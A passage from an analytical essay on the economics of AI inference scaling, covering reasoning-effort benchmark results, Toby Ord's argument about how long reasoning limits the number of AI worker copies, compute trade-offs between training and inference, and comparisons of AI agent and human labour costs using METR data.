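| High | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $340 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $870 | 98.4% | $350 |
| Low | 17.5% | $690 | 98.0% | $390 |
| None | 35.2% | $910 | 96.7% | $430 |

Effort mattered a great deal in the Standard harness, yet the best run was also the cheapest. This is probably because every move requires another call to the model, which has to reread the accumulated text, and a model that works out the rules early wastes fewer moves. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. A high effort setting makes each reply longer but can shorten the whole task, so the effort level is not a reliable measure of total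 inference compute.

The effort setting hardly mattered in the Provider Adapter harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with its effort set to "none" in that harness beat the same model at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. OpenAI had seen a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the model rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, using fewer output tokens, once it could keep its earlier reasoning. In the original runs, therefore, the model spent some of its long reasoning working out again what it had already understood.

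However, none of these ARC-AGI-3 runs was cheap. Even with effort set to "none", Astra cost about $430 per game, more than at any other setting in that harness. It may have reasoned little before each move, but it made many moves and processed a lot of text. So a small difference between low and high effort doesn't prove that a task needs little computation. The MMLU-Pro result is better evidence of that, because the model answered a single question with its reasoning switched off.

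### Problems that nobody had solved

Unsolved mathematics is the extreme case. For its FrontierMath Erdős trial in September 2026, Epoch AI took 68 open problems and set a limit of $300 or 72 hours for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two within that limit. Across all attempts, AI systems reportedly solved five at a total cost of more than $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved problem, including failed attempts.

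A single attempt at every problem, each up to the $300 limit, would have cost $20,400, and total spending was more than ten times that. The extra spending raised the number of solutions from two to five. Long and repeated reasoning can evidently produce results that a cheaper run misses, but most of the problems remained unsolved. Some may need a hundred times the budget, and others may be beyond these models at any price. We can't tell which from this trial, because a failed run looks the same in both cases.

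Few jobs, and rarely accounting or software engineering, require solving a problem that has defeated every specialist who tried. Among the workers in the copying argument, researchers looking for new ideas come closest, and takeoff scenarios often assign that job to the first copies. Costly reasoning on the hardest tasks would therefore limit AI research more than it would limit bookkeeping.

### Which tasks repay more inference

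Ord compares inference to an employee's time on the job, which suggests a rough way to predict which tasks benefit from more inference. If a competent person would do much better with a week than with ten minutes, as with a proof or a large program, a model will probably benefit too. More inference is unlikely to help with recalling a country's capital, because a person who doesn't know it will rarely remember it by thinking for a week.

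Making many attempts and keeping the best helps most where a good answer is easy to recognise, as in software and formal mathematics. A marketing plan or a proposal for a new line of research can't be checked this way, so the model has to judge its own attempts and may choose a bad one. Epoch AI notes that Ord's estimates mostly leave out such repeated sampling, so the returns to inference may be higher than he calculated.

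Many tasks also require a minimum number of steps, however good the model is. An agent repairing a program has to open files, run tests and read the results. According to Epoch AI, harder tasks often inherently require more steps, and reinforcement learning doesn't seem to fit more steps into a single pass through the weights. Better models can avoid unnecessary steps, as Astra did in the games, but they still have to run the tests.

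Even where extra inference helps, the returns diminish. Ord considers it fairly typical for scores on tests that demand a lot of reasoning to rise from 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference, although some combinations of model and test level off earlier. In that range, each ten-point gain requires slightly more than doubling the compute. Above 80%, there is less left to gain, and each point usually takes more compute. According to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, performance typically approaches a ceiling as models think for longer.

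The extra cost of the best performance can be large. In December 2025, according to ARC Prize (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37.6% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $2.20 per puzzle. Poetiq reached 54% at $30 per puzzle with a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro that refined its answers. That is almost 14 times the price for about 16 more percentage points. Customers who needed 54% in December had to pay for the long search, but seven months later Opus 5 scored 88% at High effort.

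### Larger models as an alternative to longer reasoning

A lab could avoid long reasoning if it could make models that reach the answer in fewer steps. The traditional way to do this is to spend more on pre-training. Ord relied on two earlier estimates that a 100-fold increase in training compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference. By his own estimate of how reinforcement learning compares with inference, the same gain would take a million times more reinforcement learning. If labs can still scale pre-training profitably, doing so is far more effective than scaling inference or reinforcement learning.

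Ord's conclusion that only inference was left depended on his claim that pre-training had "stalled". In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, he cited reports from unnamed lab employees that models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest gains. A shortage of good text was one possible explanation.

What is known of 2026 models only partly fits this, since pre-training had not stalled at DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, with 37 billion active parameters. V4-Pro has about a third more active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on more than twice as much text, using about three times the compute. By the estimates Ord used, that extra training would help about as much as using five times the inference on each task, while each token takes only about a third more compute.

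However, DeepSeek was catching up. V4-Pro's total of about 10^25 FLOP is roughly Ord's figure for pre-training the leading models of 2025. The largest American companies rarely publish such figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the jump from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra came from pre-training, reinforcement learning or better ways of managing the model's memory. Ord's premise remains unproven at the frontier and is too strong for the industry as a whole.

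There is also some evidence that models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Epoch AI notes that the reasoning a model can do in a single pass through its weights appears to be growing exponentially, and that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the cause. As a result, tasks that once required a long chain of thought might need far fewer tokens. Computation may fall by less than the number of tokens does, because the improvement may depend on larger models, which use more computation per token.

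The claim that the best performance needs long reasoning on every task is therefore hard to defend. Models lose little on broad tests when they reason less, and some of the longest runs were long only because the harness made the model forget. The claim is strongest for the hardest tasks. At any given date, problems at the edge of a model's ability take far more inference than the rest, and the model fails some of them even with a very large inference budget.

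The first-appearance claim is right about individual capabilities. Later models have reached the same scores with a fraction of the tokens, and nothing suggests that this has stopped. But long reasoning is still needed, because each new generation of models can attempt harder tasks, which are expensive at first. A lab can expect to run many AI workers cheaply on jobs its models already do well, but it will have to pay for long reasoning on the most difficult work its newest model can manage, at least until the next model arrives.

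## How long reasoning reduces the number of copies

A lab that has just finished a training run has a fixed number of chips, so the longer a model reasons about each task, the fewer tasks it can work on at once. Ord applied this to the copying argument in his February 2025 essay for Forethought. If a model owes its performance to 100 times more inference, the lab can run it on only 1% as many tasks as if the performance had come from pre-training. Amodei's "millions" of instances would become tens of thousands. Ord called the number of copies a key parameter for AI governance because it affects how much a new model can change the world when it is first ready.

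### Adding a multiplier to the copy count

The inference multiplier, m, is how many times more inference compute a task takes than the copy-count estimate assumed. It enters the formula as a second divisor:

worker-equivalents = available FLOP/s ÷ (baseline FLOP/s per worker-equivalent × m)

Davidson's GPT-4 cluster produces 3 million tokens a second, and his baseline worker uses 10. At m = 30, each worker uses 300 tokens a second, so the cluster supports 10,000 workers instead of 300,000.

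Capability per token, 1 ÷ m, expresses the same adjustment. A model with a capability per token of 0.01 needs 100 tokens to do what the baseline assumes takes one. The last column below applies the multiplier to the cluster that might exist in 2030, which would support about 28 million baseline workers if parameters and training data grow together.

| Capability per token | m | Workers on the GPT-4 cluster | Workers on a 2030 cluster |
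|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 300,000 | 28 million |
| 0.1 | 10 | 30,000 | 2.8 million |
| 0.033 | 30 | 10,000 | 930,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 3,000 | 280,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 300 | 28,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 30 | 2,800 |

At m = 100, the 2030 cluster would still support almost as many workers as Davidson calculated for GPT-4 with no multiplier. At m = 10,000, it would support 2,800, near the bottom of the range for the number of people who now work on frontier AI. Multipliers of that size have occurred in tests. Ord points out that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute on ARC-AGI as the small reasoning model o1-mini, and its score had not levelled off. But ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles, and nobody has shown that an ordinary job needs a multiplier anywhere near that large.

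The multiplier m depends on the baseline. A model that uses 1,000 tokens a second has m = 100 against Davidson's baseline of 10 tokens a second, but m = 600 against Aschenbrenner's 100 tokens a minute. Both baselines give 3,000 workers on the GPT-4 cluster, provided that the same baseline is used in both parts of the formula. Because m measures computation rather than length, and attention takes more computation per token as the text grows, a chain of thought 100 times as long can have a multiplier above 100.

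Few good measurements of the multiplier m exist for real jobs. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the number of tokens per unit of useful work a poorly measured variable. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* divides the tokens that AI processes in a day by the "effective tokens" a person processes when reading, thinking and writing. This gives about 7 million digital workers, but the count covers only tasks that AI can already do, and m matters most for the tasks it leaves out.

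### Jobs that are mostly easy

Few jobs are equally hard all the way through. Suppose that 90% of the baseline tokens in a job need no extra reasoning, and the other 10% need 100 times more. The average multiplier is:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9

The GPT-4 cluster could then support 300,000 ÷ 10.9, or about 27,500 workers. The hard tenth of the job takes up 92% of the computation, so ignoring it would give an estimate of nearly 300,000 workers, about 11 times too high. Applying the peak multiplier of 100 to the whole job would give 3,000, about 9 times too low.

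The average determines the size of the workforce, and very different jobs can have almost the same average:

| Share of baseline tokens that need more reasoning | m for that share | Average m | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 2.0 | 151,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 10.9 | 27,500 |
| 50% | 100 | 50.5 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 11.0 | 27,300 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 11.0 | 27,300 |

We can therefore infer little about the number of copies from a run that costs 10,000 times the usual amount until we know how often a worker would need one. Making routine work cheaper would add few copies. Even if the easy 90% of the mixed job cost nothing, the average multiplier would fall only from 10.9 to 10. Cutting the multiplier on the hard part from 100 to 30 would have a larger effect, raising the workforce to about 77,000.

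Forethought's essay also notes that a user can spend 1,000 times the normal amount on a deep mathematics problem and the normal amount on everything else, whereas a larger model costs more to run on every task. The saving depends on identifying the hard parts in advance. If the system in the mixed job misclassified a tenth of the easy work as hard, the average multiplier would rise to 19.8 and the workforce would shrink to about 15,000.

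A lab that is short of chips could also leave the hard part to people. The same cluster that could do all the work of only 27,500 jobs could do the easy nine-tenths of about 333,000. The remaining tenth would take about 33,000 professionals working full time, if the share of tokens matches the share of working hours. This works for a tax office that can pass difficult returns to a senior accountant, but less well for an engineer's debugging session, where the difficult step comes in the middle and depends on everything before it.

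### How much training the extra inference replaces

To compare a model that reasons for longer with one that had more training, Ord uses a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Ord estimates that ten times more inference improves a model as much as 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more pre-training. This figure comes from the middle of a range in earlier research, which found that ten times more inference is worth between 3 and 10 times more pre-training. At this rate, 100 times more inference is worth 1.4 orders of magnitude more pre-training, or about 25 times more.

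In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, to play the board game Hex. He found a simple relationship between the amount of computation added in training and the amount it could replace during play. This surprised him at first, because he had expected a given improvement to take much less computation during play than in training. His explanation was that search during play has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the program across all the positions it might meet.

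Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated the Hex experiment and found that the amount of search needed to replace training compute changes with skill. Weak players needed about 40 times more search to cut training compute by a factor of 10, while strong players needed 13 times more search to cut it by a factor of 40. The tradeoff disappeared near perfect play, because larger networks could not reach that level without search.

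They also looked at language models and other systems, and estimated what could be gained relative to a model like GPT-4:

| Kind of task | Increase in inference | Saving in training |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with solutions that are cheap to check | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

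The last row is based on programming problems and formal proofs, and Villalobos and Atkinson did not expect many economically important tasks to fit that category. They thought that combining techniques could reduce training compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, because methods that work in similar ways interfere with each other.

These estimates predate reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked them against newer data in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with ten times as much computation needed 111,300. That is a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, although he reports 1.4. The smaller models probably also used less computation per token. If they had a third as many active parameters,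 the gap in computation would be less than a factor of five, and inference would be a better substitute for training than Ord assumed.

Extra reasoning can substitute for training only up to a point. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off with more tokens in every period he examined, and that models with more training did better at any given number of tokens. The rate of substitution also depends on the task. He compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, which had nine times as much training compute. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, a test of agents. A single number like 0.7 is useful for rough arithmetic over one or two orders of magnitude, but unreliable beyond that.

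The exchange rate also changes Ord's figure of 1%. He compares a model that uses 100 times more inference with an equally capable model that had more pre-training. By his rule, the second model needs 25 times the pre-training. If its parameters and data grow together, it has five times as many parameters and needs five times as much compute to run. On the same chips, the lab could therefore run a fifth as many copies of the larger model as of the original, but only a hundredth as many with long reasoning, which is 5% of the larger model's number. If each lab uses only the cluster it trained on, the gap is wider, because training the larger model in the same time took 25 times the chips. The lab with the larger model could then run five times as many copies as the original lab could at m = 1, and long reasoning leaves only 0.2% as many.

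### Total cost over a model's lifetime

Whether a lab would choose long reasoning depends on how often people use the model. Ord adds up all the computation in a model's lifetime:

C ≈ ND + post-training + dNI

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, d is the number of times someone uses the model, and I is the number of tokens it generates each time. Deployment uses more compute than pre-training once d × I exceeds D, or 3D with the constants of 6 and 2 that Ord leaves out. If long reasoning multiplies I by m, deployment reaches that point after 1/m as many answers.

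When training makes up most of the total cost, ten times as much inference hardly changes the total, but ten times as much pre-training raises it almost tenfold. When deployment makes up most of the cost, ten times as much inference raises the total almost tenfold, while ten times as much pre-training only about triples it, because the model has about three times as many parameters to run.

We can use Ord's numbers to compare two ways of making the same improvement. Take a trillion parameters, 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. One lab uses 100 times more inference on each answer, and the other uses 25 times more pre-training. Leaving out post-training, the totals in FLOP are:

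| Answers over the model's lifetime | 100 times more inference | 25 times more pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| 1 billion | 2.6 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| 7.6 billion | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 100 billion | 2 × 10^28 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| 1 trillion | 2 × 10^29 | 1.2 × 10^28 |

The totals are equal at 7.6 billion answers. SemiAnalysis estimated that ChatGPT users sent about 195 million queries a day in 2023, and a product with that much use would pass the break-even point in 39 days. A lab that wants to answer a million research questions should therefore let the model reason for longer, but one running a mass-market assistant should train a better model if it can. Villalobos and Atkinson similarly expected companies to offer cheap-to-run models to the public and to have more capable versions that used too much inference for wide release.

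The same reasoning suggests how a lab should divide its compute between training and deployment. With Ord's exchange rate, and models whose size grows with the square root of training compute, a lab needs the least total compute to reach a given level of performance when it uses about 1.1 times as much for deployment as for training. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* recommends an equal split, which is close to this ratio. It uses the rule of thumb from Villalobos and Atkinson that cutting compute tenfold on one side requires increasing it somewhat more than tenfold on the other. A lab with many customers would therefore not choose m = 100 for everything unless more pre-training had stopped producing worthwhile gains.

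Labs can also make the opposite trade, spending more on training so that they can run more copies. A lab can cut the cost of running a model by a factor of five by training a smaller one on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, which takes about 16 times the training compute. Another method is pruning, which removes the least important weights and retrains the model several times. Villalobos and Atkinson calculate that removing 90% of the weights this way takes about 4.5 times the training compute. Labs already use the first method heavily. According to Ruiloba Portilla, models have shrunk by about 40% a year relative to the size Chinchilla scaling recommends.

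Ord's formula has no term for experiments. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to neither inference nor training runs. Some of that compute could run AI workers instead, so a lab might be able to run more copies than its training cluster alone would allow, but it would then run fewer experiments.

### Fewer workers or slower ones

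In a footnote added to the revised version of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord wrote that long reasoning might be better thought of as slowing AI workers down than as reducing their number. Amodei expects AI to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. If every task takes 100 times as many tokens, generated one after another, the same model works at 10% to 100% of human speed. Ord notes that both descriptions give the same reduction in human-equivalent work done per day.

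One long chain of thought and many parallel attempts can use the same total number of tokens but take very different amounts of time. At Davidson's baseline, a task that takes a professional an eight-hour day requires 288,000 tokens, which a model running at 50 tokens a second produces in 96 minutes. At m = 100, the task requires 100 times as many tokens, or 28.8 million. Producing them in one long chain of thought takes 160 hours, or nearly a week. Splitting them among 100 simultaneous attempts takes 96 minutes, plus the time needed to choose the best attempt. The GPT-4 cluster finishes 9,000 such tasks a day either way, but it has 60,000 in progress at once with long chains and 600 with parallel attempts.

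The delay matters most in research and other work where each step depends on the one before. Ten such steps would take 16 hours with parallel attempts but more than two months with long chains, which is longer than a person would take. But parallel attempts can't always replace a long chain, because some problems need a long argument in which every step builds on the last.

Parallel reasoning and faster hardware could each remove part of the delay. Lukas Finnveden's *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023) describes how parallel reasoning could work. Since a model reads a whole prompt in one pass, an AI could split into ten copies, follow ten lines of thought, read all the results almost at once and split again. On hardware, a reader later reported in a comment on the post that specialised chips could run a large open-weight model at about 1,000 tokens a second,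 probably at a much higher cost per token. At that speed the 160-hour chain would take eight hours, as long as the professional takes. If each token also takes more chip time, the lab can run fewer workers at that speed.

### Large amounts of mediocre thinking

In his post, Finnveden also objects to treating a high multiplier as weakening the copying argument. He expected a high multiplier before reasoning models existed, but still expected AI to transform research.

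He estimated the world's supply of AI chips at 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s and assumed that a quarter of it would train one model for a year and then run it. He allowed 4 FLOP per parameter for each token instead of 2, because chips typically reach only half their peak speed. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the model would have about 11 trillion parameters, and the same chips could generate about 23 million tokens a second, enough for about 500,000 streams at 50 tokens a second each. He regarded this as a rough lower bound, since larger training runs would support more streams.

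There are far fewer human AI researchers than that, so if one token were worth as much as a second of a researcher's thinking, AI would do vastly more research than people. Finnveden concluded that AI must overtake human researchers earlier, when each token is still worth much less. The AI would make up the difference by thinking at length, dividing problems into small parts, or generating many solutions and choosing among them. It might look to a user like a single brilliant system, even though most of the thinking behind it would be mediocre.

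By his numbers, a fleet that produces 23 million tokens a second can match 10,000 researchers while using 2,300 tokens for every second that one researcher works. Long reasoning could thus raise each AI researcher's token use to 230 times Davidson's baseline of 10 tokens per second (m = 230), and AI would still double the research workforce. Davidson's much smaller GPT-4 cluster could match 10,000 researchers at m = 30.

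Finnveden notes in a footnote that the argument depends on quantity or speed being able to make up for a lack of intelligence. If they can't, people will keep doing most AI research until a model becomes good enough, and that model may need little extra reasoning. The evidence from mathematics is mixed, since long and repeated runs solved a few open problems but left most unsolved. The reader who commented on Finnveden's post doubted that "mediocre thinking" was the right description, because inference scaling sometimes improves the quality of the work and not just its quantity. Finnveden replied that many weak steps could still together be as useful as better thinking.

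Even if he is right, his argument supports a weaker claim than the usual copying argument. When AI first matches human researchers in this way, the fleet does about as much research as the people do, rather than suddenly supplying millions of additional experts.

### Fewer workers sooner or more workers later

Ord's 1% figure comes from comparing two models of equal ability, one of which had more pre-training. But when a lab first reaches human-level performance through long reasoning, the model with more pre-training may not exist yet. Villalobos and Atkinson noted that human-level AI might become possible with much less training compute if developers accepted more expensive inference. Long reasoning would then make the first AI workers available sooner, and the fair comparison would be between having a few workers now and having many later.

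Suppose a lab with Davidson's cluster could reach human level either now, with m = 100, or after 25 times more pre-training, with m = 1. Ord cites an estimate that pre-training compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, and says growth seems to have slowed since. At the old rate, 25 times more compute would take two years. The lab can have 3,000 workers now. In two years, it will have 25 times the chips and a model that uses five times as much compute per token, but m will have fallen from 100 to 1, so it can have 1.5 million workers. Using long reasoning in the meantime doesn't reduce that later number.

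If more pre-training no longer helps, the lab still needs m = 100 after two years, so 25 times as many chips give it 75,000 workers instead of 1.5 million. Ord's argument is strongest in this case, which he was considering when he wrote the essay.

A lab would also have to decide whether to use extra compute for more workers or better ones. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* gives an example in which a lab has used 10^26 FLOP on training and the same amount on inference. The lab can double its output by using another 10^26 FLOP to run twice as many copies. It could instead add that compute to training and get the same increase from a more efficient model, without using more compute for inference. According to Epoch AI, such trades work only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

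In both cases, m stays at 100 for two years. This is probably too pessimistic, because later models tend to need fewer tokens for the same work. Chips are also becoming better suited to running agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much agentic inference. If that rate continued for two years, the 75,000 workers would become about 235,000, even with no further improvement in the models.

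## What an hour of AI work costs compared with a human wage

The fourth premise of the copying argument is that an hour of AI work costs less than a professional's hourly wage. In his essay for Forethought, Ord argued that this might be false for the first human-level systems. Earlier trends suggested that such systems would cost much less than the people they could replace. But if performance comes from inference, each tenfold increase in inference compute can raise the running cost by up to ten times. AI could then, for a period, be able to do a professional's job but cost more than the professional. Ord kept this claim in the revised version of the essay.

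At GPT-5.5's price, Davidson's baseline of 10 tokens a second costs about $1.08 an hour. A professional who costs $120 an hour is therefore cheaper than the AI once the inference multiplier m passes about 111, and a bookkeeper who costs $30 an hour is cheaper once it passes about 28. Both thresholds would be lower if we included charges for the text the model reads.

The copying argument also assumes that AI workers will earn the money to rent more chips, so it only works if AI is much cheaper than people. If an AI worker earns $120 an hour and costs $1.08, the profit from one hour pays for 110 more hours. At m = 100 the worker costs $108, and the $12 profit pays for less than seven more minutes. At m = 200 the lab loses $96 on every hour, so it can't expand this way. Ord thought researchers might use a period when costs were this high to study human-level systems, or demonstrate them to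 political leaders, before the systems transformed society.

He acknowledged that "human-level" is a blurry threshold, because AI is already much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. For any particular job, we can still ask whether the first AI to do it better than people will cost more than their wages.

### The worry before reasoning models

Before reasoning models, people who expected human-level AI to come from much larger models had a similar worry. In 2023, GPT-4 cost 6 cents per 1,000 output tokens. Suppose human-level AI needed 300 times as much training compute, and each token also cost 300 times as much. A person talking at 130 words a minute produces about 10,400 tokens an hour, so an AI working at that rate would cost about $187 an hour, or $375,000 for a working year.

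The usual reply was that running costs grow more slowly than training costs. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model trained with 300 times the compute is only about 17 times as large, so an hour of its work would cost about $11. At Davidson's more generous 10 tokens a second, the two estimates would be $650 and $37.

This reply doesn't help with long reasoning, because the cost of a task rises at least in proportion to the number of tokens it takes.

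### Hourly cost on METR's chart

Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), looked for evidence of rising costs in METR's data. Over the about seven years in which time horizons grew from seconds to hours, models' parameter counts grew 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains offset part of the cost, but nobody had published how much.

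A longer task should cost more, whoever does it, so Ord proposed to measure the hourly cost:

hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's 50% horizon ÷ length of that horizon in human hours

If AI's time horizon and the cost of completing a task of that length both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost grows faster, the best AI becomes less competitive with people even as its horizon gets longer. Ord compared this to Formula 1, where the cars show what is possible but not what is practical.

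Ord compared hourly costs using a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. METR's total spending on each model was unsuitable because, to find the best a model can do, METR lets it run until more computation no longer helps, and sometimes far beyond that point. The chart plots time horizon against cost for several models and for people, with logarithmic scales on both axes. On such a chart, every line of constant hourly cost has a slope of 1, because doubling both the cost and the length of the task leaves their ratio unchanged. The line for people has a slope close to 1, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task.

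The curves for AI models start out steeper and then flatten. Ord drew the cheapest line of constant hourly cost that touched each curve, and called the point of contact the model's "sweet spot". At that point, 10% more spending makes the horizon 10% longer, and beyond it returns diminish. He put the "saturation point" where 10% more spending makes the horizon only 1% longer, a cutoff he admitted was somewhat arbitrary.

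The chart gave these figures for 2025:

| Worker | Hourly cost |
|---|---|
| Human software engineer, at best | $120 |
| Grok 4 at its cheapest point | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 where its curve finally levels off | $13 |
| GPT-5 on 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 on 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 at its cheapest point | $40 |
| o3 at its limit of 1.5 hours | $350 |

By this reading, GPT-5 cost $9.75 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a 2-hour task, so a horizon 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at their cheapest points and at their saturation points. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially.

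Ord listed several weaknesses in his analysis. METR had apparently estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer reasoning models from those of o1, so the true costs could be several times lower. Those models account for all the hourly costs above $13 in the table. The chart covered few models, and some of them gave answers only when the budget had nearly run out, which hid their earlier progress. Ord also compared hourly cost with time horizon instead of release date and did not fit a trend line. A later METR chart that counted tokens instead of dollars showed the same correlation, but a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others.

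Dividing a budget on this chart by the corresponding horizon can also overstate the hourly cost. The cost axis shows the most that a model may spend on each task, and many tasks use far less. The horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths, so a few successes on very long tasks can raise it. Suppose a model can do some four-hour tasks for $20 each, or $5 an hour, and that allowing it $20 per task raises its fitted horizon to two hours. Ord's method would then give a cost of $20 for a two-hour task, although at $5 an hour the task would cost $10.

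METR has also released token counts for individual runs, which give much lower figures. At public token prices, successful runs near a model's 50% horizon have typically cost about 3% of what a person would, and this share hasn't risen from one generation of models to the next. Successful runs are probably cheaper than average, so 3% may be too low for a typical task, but a steep rise in hourly costs should still have shown up in these runs. Much of the growth in cost per run seems to come from models taking on longer tasks, which doesn't make AI less competitive with people.

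### Paying for failures and checks

At a model's 50% horizon, half of its attempts fail, and the customer pays for those too. Someone also has to find out which attempts failed. Suppose a firm gives every task to the AI first, checks the result, and has a person redo the failures. If a is the cost of an attempt, c the cost of checking it, p the chance of success and H the cost of having a person do the task, then:

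expected cost = a + c + (1 − p) × H

The firm saves money by trying the AI first only if this is less than H, which simplifies to:

a + c < p × H

For Ord's two GPT-5 cases, with p = 50%, the rule gives:

| | 45-minute task | 2-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a person at $120 an hour | $90 | $240 |
| Most the firm should pay for an attempt and a check | $45 | $120 |
| Cost of a GPT-5 attempt | $9.75 | $240 |
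| Money left for checking | $35.25 | none |

On the 45-minute task, trying the AI first saves money if a $120-an-hour engineer can check the result in under about 18 minutes. On the 2-hour task, the attempt costs twice the break-even limit, before counting the time to check it. Even if GPT-5 always succeeded and checking were free, the firm would only break even.

The firm could also spend less on each attempt. If it limited GPT-5 to $9.75 on a two-hour task and spent $30 on a 15-minute check, the attempt would save money if it succeeded more than about one time in six. Firms can therefore avoid part of the high cost at the end of a model's curve by giving up the last bit of performance.

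Another way to account for failures is to divide the cost of an attempt by the chance of success, which gives the average cost of one correct answer when the model keeps trying. Erol and colleagues introduced this measure, called "cost-of-pass", in 2025, and METR (2026) describes it in a review of ways to measure agents. Excluding the cost of checking answers, a correct answer from GPT-5 would cost $19.50 on the 45-minute task and $480 on the 2-hour task. The comparison with a person gives the same result as before.

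This calculation assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success, which is often wrong. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a task that the model always fails only adds to the cost. A firm that could recognise those tasks in advance would give them straight to a person. Erol and colleagues also calculate what the cost would be if each problem always went to whichever model or human expert could solve it most cheaply.

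Checks can also miss errors. Suppose the firm's check on the 45-minute task misses one bad result in ten, and each missed error costs the firm $1,000. The expected cost of failures then rises from $45 to $90.50 per task, which is more than the $90 a person would have cost. The last gains in reliability can therefore be worth far more than earlier ones, as in METR's example of going from 95% to 100% compared with going from 40% to 45%.

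Setting up a good check can also take a lot of work. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) tested agents on a small local computer and found that electricity was the smallest cost and labour the largest. For each new type of task, someone had to write an independent verification script, calibrate the criteria and stop one run from reading another's answers. If that took an engineer 40 hours at $120 an hour, it would cost $4,800. This would add $48 to each task if spread over 100 tasks, which is more than the limit for the 45-minute task, but only 48 cents if spread over 10,000. AI work is therefore cheapest where a firm has many similar tasks.

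### What agents cost in 2026

METR (2026) has since compared the dollar cost of human and agent work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR interviewed two prolific contributors, had an AI model estimate the effort behind other entries, and concluded that people need about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500.

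METR then had six models work on their own, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each run could cost up to $10,000 over five days, including the model and the chips for its experiments. METR defines the "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an agent and people would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more than people would for the same money.

The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, as their apparent gains disappeared when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, with a horizon of $2,300, and Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%, with a horizon of $3,300. If Opus 4.8 used its full budget, each 1% cost about $6,700, more than two and a half times as much as human work.

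These results depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% speedup took only $1,000 of human work, Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon would fall to $120, and if it took $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. METR thinks it has probably underestimated human effort, because contributors also spend time reading and discussing ideas that lead to later records. But the contest's maintainer thought only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup, and 50% of GPT-5.5's, came from changes worth adopting.

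The experiment provides little evidence about costly reasoning, because running experiments on the chips made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs. Free tokens would therefore have saved at most about 30%. METR expects that a more efficient setup would lower the cost but probably not increase the speedup. The agents mostly adjusted settings and seldom found the broader improvements that people contribute.

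An employer would normally stop paying for an agent well before the expenditure horizon, where the agent costs as much as the human work it replaces. METR suggests paying for the agent only until another dollar would achieve more if spent on a person. In Ord's figures for GPT-5, spending $9.75 on the agent replaces $90 of human work and saves about $80, while spending $240 replaces $240 of human work and saves nothing.

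The newer models beat people over a wider range of budgets than the older ones did, which suggests that progress is not making AI less competitive. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 performs similarly to its predecessor with 26% fewer steps on average, so its results might be better still.

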